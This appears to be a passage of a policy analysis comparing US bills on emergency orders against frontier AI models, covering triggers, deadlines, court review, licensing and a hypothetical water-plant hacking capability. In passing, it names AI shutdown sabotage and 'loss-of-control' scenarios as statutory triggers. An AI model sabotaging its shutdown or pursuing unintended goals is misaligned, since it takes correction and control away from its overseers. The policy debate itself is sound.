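| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable on new findings | Decision within 30 days of the lab's request; the Commerce Department must justify the order | Federal trial court in Washington, but only after a final order |
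| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that has already happened outside testing | No limit | The lab has 48 hours to petition the Department of Homeland Security, which has five days to answer | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| Center for American Progress | Not specified | Temporary, with no stated length | Not specified | Judicial review, and possibly an override by Congress |

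The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary restrict a model's use by Americans and even the lab's internal use, which export law does not allow. He would have to explain each order and state what would end it. The lab could apply to have the order lifted, and he would have 14 days to answer. He could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. That limit is worth having because the Securities and Exchange Commission once kept a stock suspended for more than a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority to do so.

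The bill has a serious gap in court review, because no judge could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. Before then, the only check is a hearing officer whom the secretary chooses. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the lab might never get a ruling on it, so an order as short as the one on Fable 5 could escape review. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether the exception covers a claim that the secretary used a valid power to retaliate. Courts are reluctant to read a law as blocking constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but it would be safer to state in the bill that courts can hear such claims.

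The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the power as the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would stop a president from using export law to avoid the hearing, at least if the order's stated reason was such a risk. An official who cited a smaller danger, or the risk of Chinese spies using the model, could still try the existing powers. The clause would also not prevent a supply chain designation based on contract terms.

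The AI Kill Switch Act copies the deadlines in aviation rules but not the independent reviewer. A lab would appeal to the department that issued the order, and the appeal would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. The lab could then go to court, but the order would have no expiry date.

The bill's trigger is narrower than its announcement suggests. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires the department to find that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, and a model sabotaging its own shutdown. A report that users could get around a model's safeguards would not be enough, so the bill would not have authorized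 the Fable 5 order.

In another respect the trigger is too broad. It covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, including by acting against instructions in a "high-stakes context". If the Pentagon is the operator and Claude refuses an order because Anthropic trained it to, a government lawyer could argue that the refusal is a loss of control. Anthropic would answer that it intended the refusal. Congress could settle this by excluding refusals that a developer has disclosed.

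The Center for American Progress would apply its safeguards "regardless of the authority used", which would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause. Its proposed congressional override is less promising because the president could veto it, just as the president can veto a resolution to end an IEEPA emergency. Automatic expiry protects a lab better because it doesn't require a vote in Congress.

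### The defense bill

The annual defense bill could change the supply chain laws. Legis1, which follows Congress, reported that members of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee planned to use the bill to address disputes with AI vendors. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

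An amendment by Representative George Whitesides, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, would require notice and a chance to respond for American suppliers with security clearances, as well as more reporting to Congress. It would cover Anthropic, which has a top secret facility clearance. But Section 4713 already requires notice in ordinary cases, and the Pentagon avoided giving it by claiming urgency. The amendment would help most if it also limited the urgency exception. It would not change the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of a supply chain risk.

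According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the bill by mid-October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the two chambers as working to reconcile them. It is uncertain whether the final bill will include the amendment.

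Duffy's simpler proposal is for Congress to state that powers meant for foreign adversaries may not be used for political retribution against American companies. This would help a company that can prove a political motive. Congress could go further and limit the supply chain laws to foreign suppliers, but then the Pentagon could not use them against an American engineer who secretly sabotaged a model. Limiting these laws to deceptive conduct would protect open disagreement and still cover the saboteur.

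### Objections to licensing by statute

An emergency order stops a model that officials have found dangerous, while a license requirement stops every covered model until officials approve it. The FRONTIER Act would require large labs to register and publish safety plans, but not to wait for approval.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is closer to a license. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

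The case for licensing is that problems are easier to fix before release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June order part of "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason". On this view, a public test applied to every lab would be both fairer and safer.

Critics can respond that a hostile official could block a model by leaving its license application unanswered. An emergency order, by contrast, requires officials to act, give a reason and defend it. The maximum review period that De Mooy proposed would help, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the testers ran out of time.

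A court could also strike down licensing on free speech grounds. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the government's existing license requirement for publishing encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. Requiring a license to publish model weights would raise similar questions, although weights are harder to describe as speech than code that programmers write and read.

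Thresholds are another weakness, which the FRONTIER Act shares. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that number but not lower it. This prevents the department from gradually extending the law to small developers. But if better methods let a small lab train a dangerous model below the threshold, the department could not use the emergency power until Congress changed the law.

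Some critics think the current proposals require too little. A safety group made that complaint about an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, argues that the government would "see a lot" but could act only on large events. For example, a lab would have 72 hours to report that it had lost control of a model, but the secretary could restrict the model only if catastrophic risk was imminent. This gap lets labs report smaller problems without much fear of a shutdown, but it may also leave officials unable to act while a problem grows.

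Any statute could also strengthen an administration that wants to abuse it. Courts are more likely to uphold an order when Congress has clearly authorized it, and the FRONTIER Act would give the power to the same official who sent Anthropic the June letter. The bill would still improve labs' position if its limits worked, but that depends on details such as the gap in court review.

### A dangerous capability a week before release

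Suppose a lab plans to release a hosted model on a Monday. A week earlier, its testers find that the model can take over the control systems of water treatment plants without human help. The lab tells the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, the same day.

Under current powers, CAISI can test the model but cannot delay it. The White House would probably ask the lab to wait, as it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If the lab agreed, officials would have no deadline for answering, and there would be no public list of what to fix. The lab could start work on a filter that blocked requests about water plants, but officials might want something else.

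If the lab refused, Lutnick could send it an export control letter. The lab would then have to cancel the launch if it could not check its customers' nationality. If it could, it might release the model to Americans on schedule, and a foreign hacker would only need a stolen American account to use it. The government's other powers would not stop a sale to the public. A supply chain designation would keep the model out of military systems, and the Defense Production Act might let officials demand information.

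Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would not necessarily have to report the finding on Monday. The bill requires quick reports of stolen weights, loss of control and similar incidents, but not of every dangerous ability that a test reveals. A lab that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years and had over $5 billion in revenue would also have a licensed outside assessor. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. A smaller lab would be reporting voluntarily.

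If the lab does report on Monday, the secretary could warn it on Tuesday that an order is likely and give it a chance to fix the problem. The lab might postpone the launch, or first release the model only to security teams at water utilities. Either could make an order unnecessary.

If the lab insisted on launching, the secretary could issue a provisional order on Friday. The order would cover both American and foreign users, and it could be limited to certain uses or users. It would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it, such as a filter blocking 99% of a set of attack requests in government tests.

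If the lab had a filter ready two weeks later, it could apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have another two weeks to answer. The order could last 28 days, ten days longer than the export controls on Fable 5, and delay the launch by 25 days. A statute with deadlines can be slower than a negotiation, but the lab would benefit from knowing what to build and when the order would run out.

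If the lab thought the danger was exaggerated, it would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, and the provisional order would lapse after 45 days unless he issued a final one. The lab could go to court only then. Under aviation's rule, an independent board would review the emergency within a week of the order, while the model stayed offline.

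The AI Kill Switch Act would not authorize any order here, because the model has done nothing outside testing. The department could act only after an incident, such as an attack on a water plant.

The result under the FRONTIER Act would change if the model could only help hackers steal data from a few companies. The secretary could not honestly find a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so he could not use the emergency power. But the exclusivity clause would not clearly stop him from sending an export control letter instead. The lab would then have fewer protections against an order about a minor danger than against one about a catastrophe.
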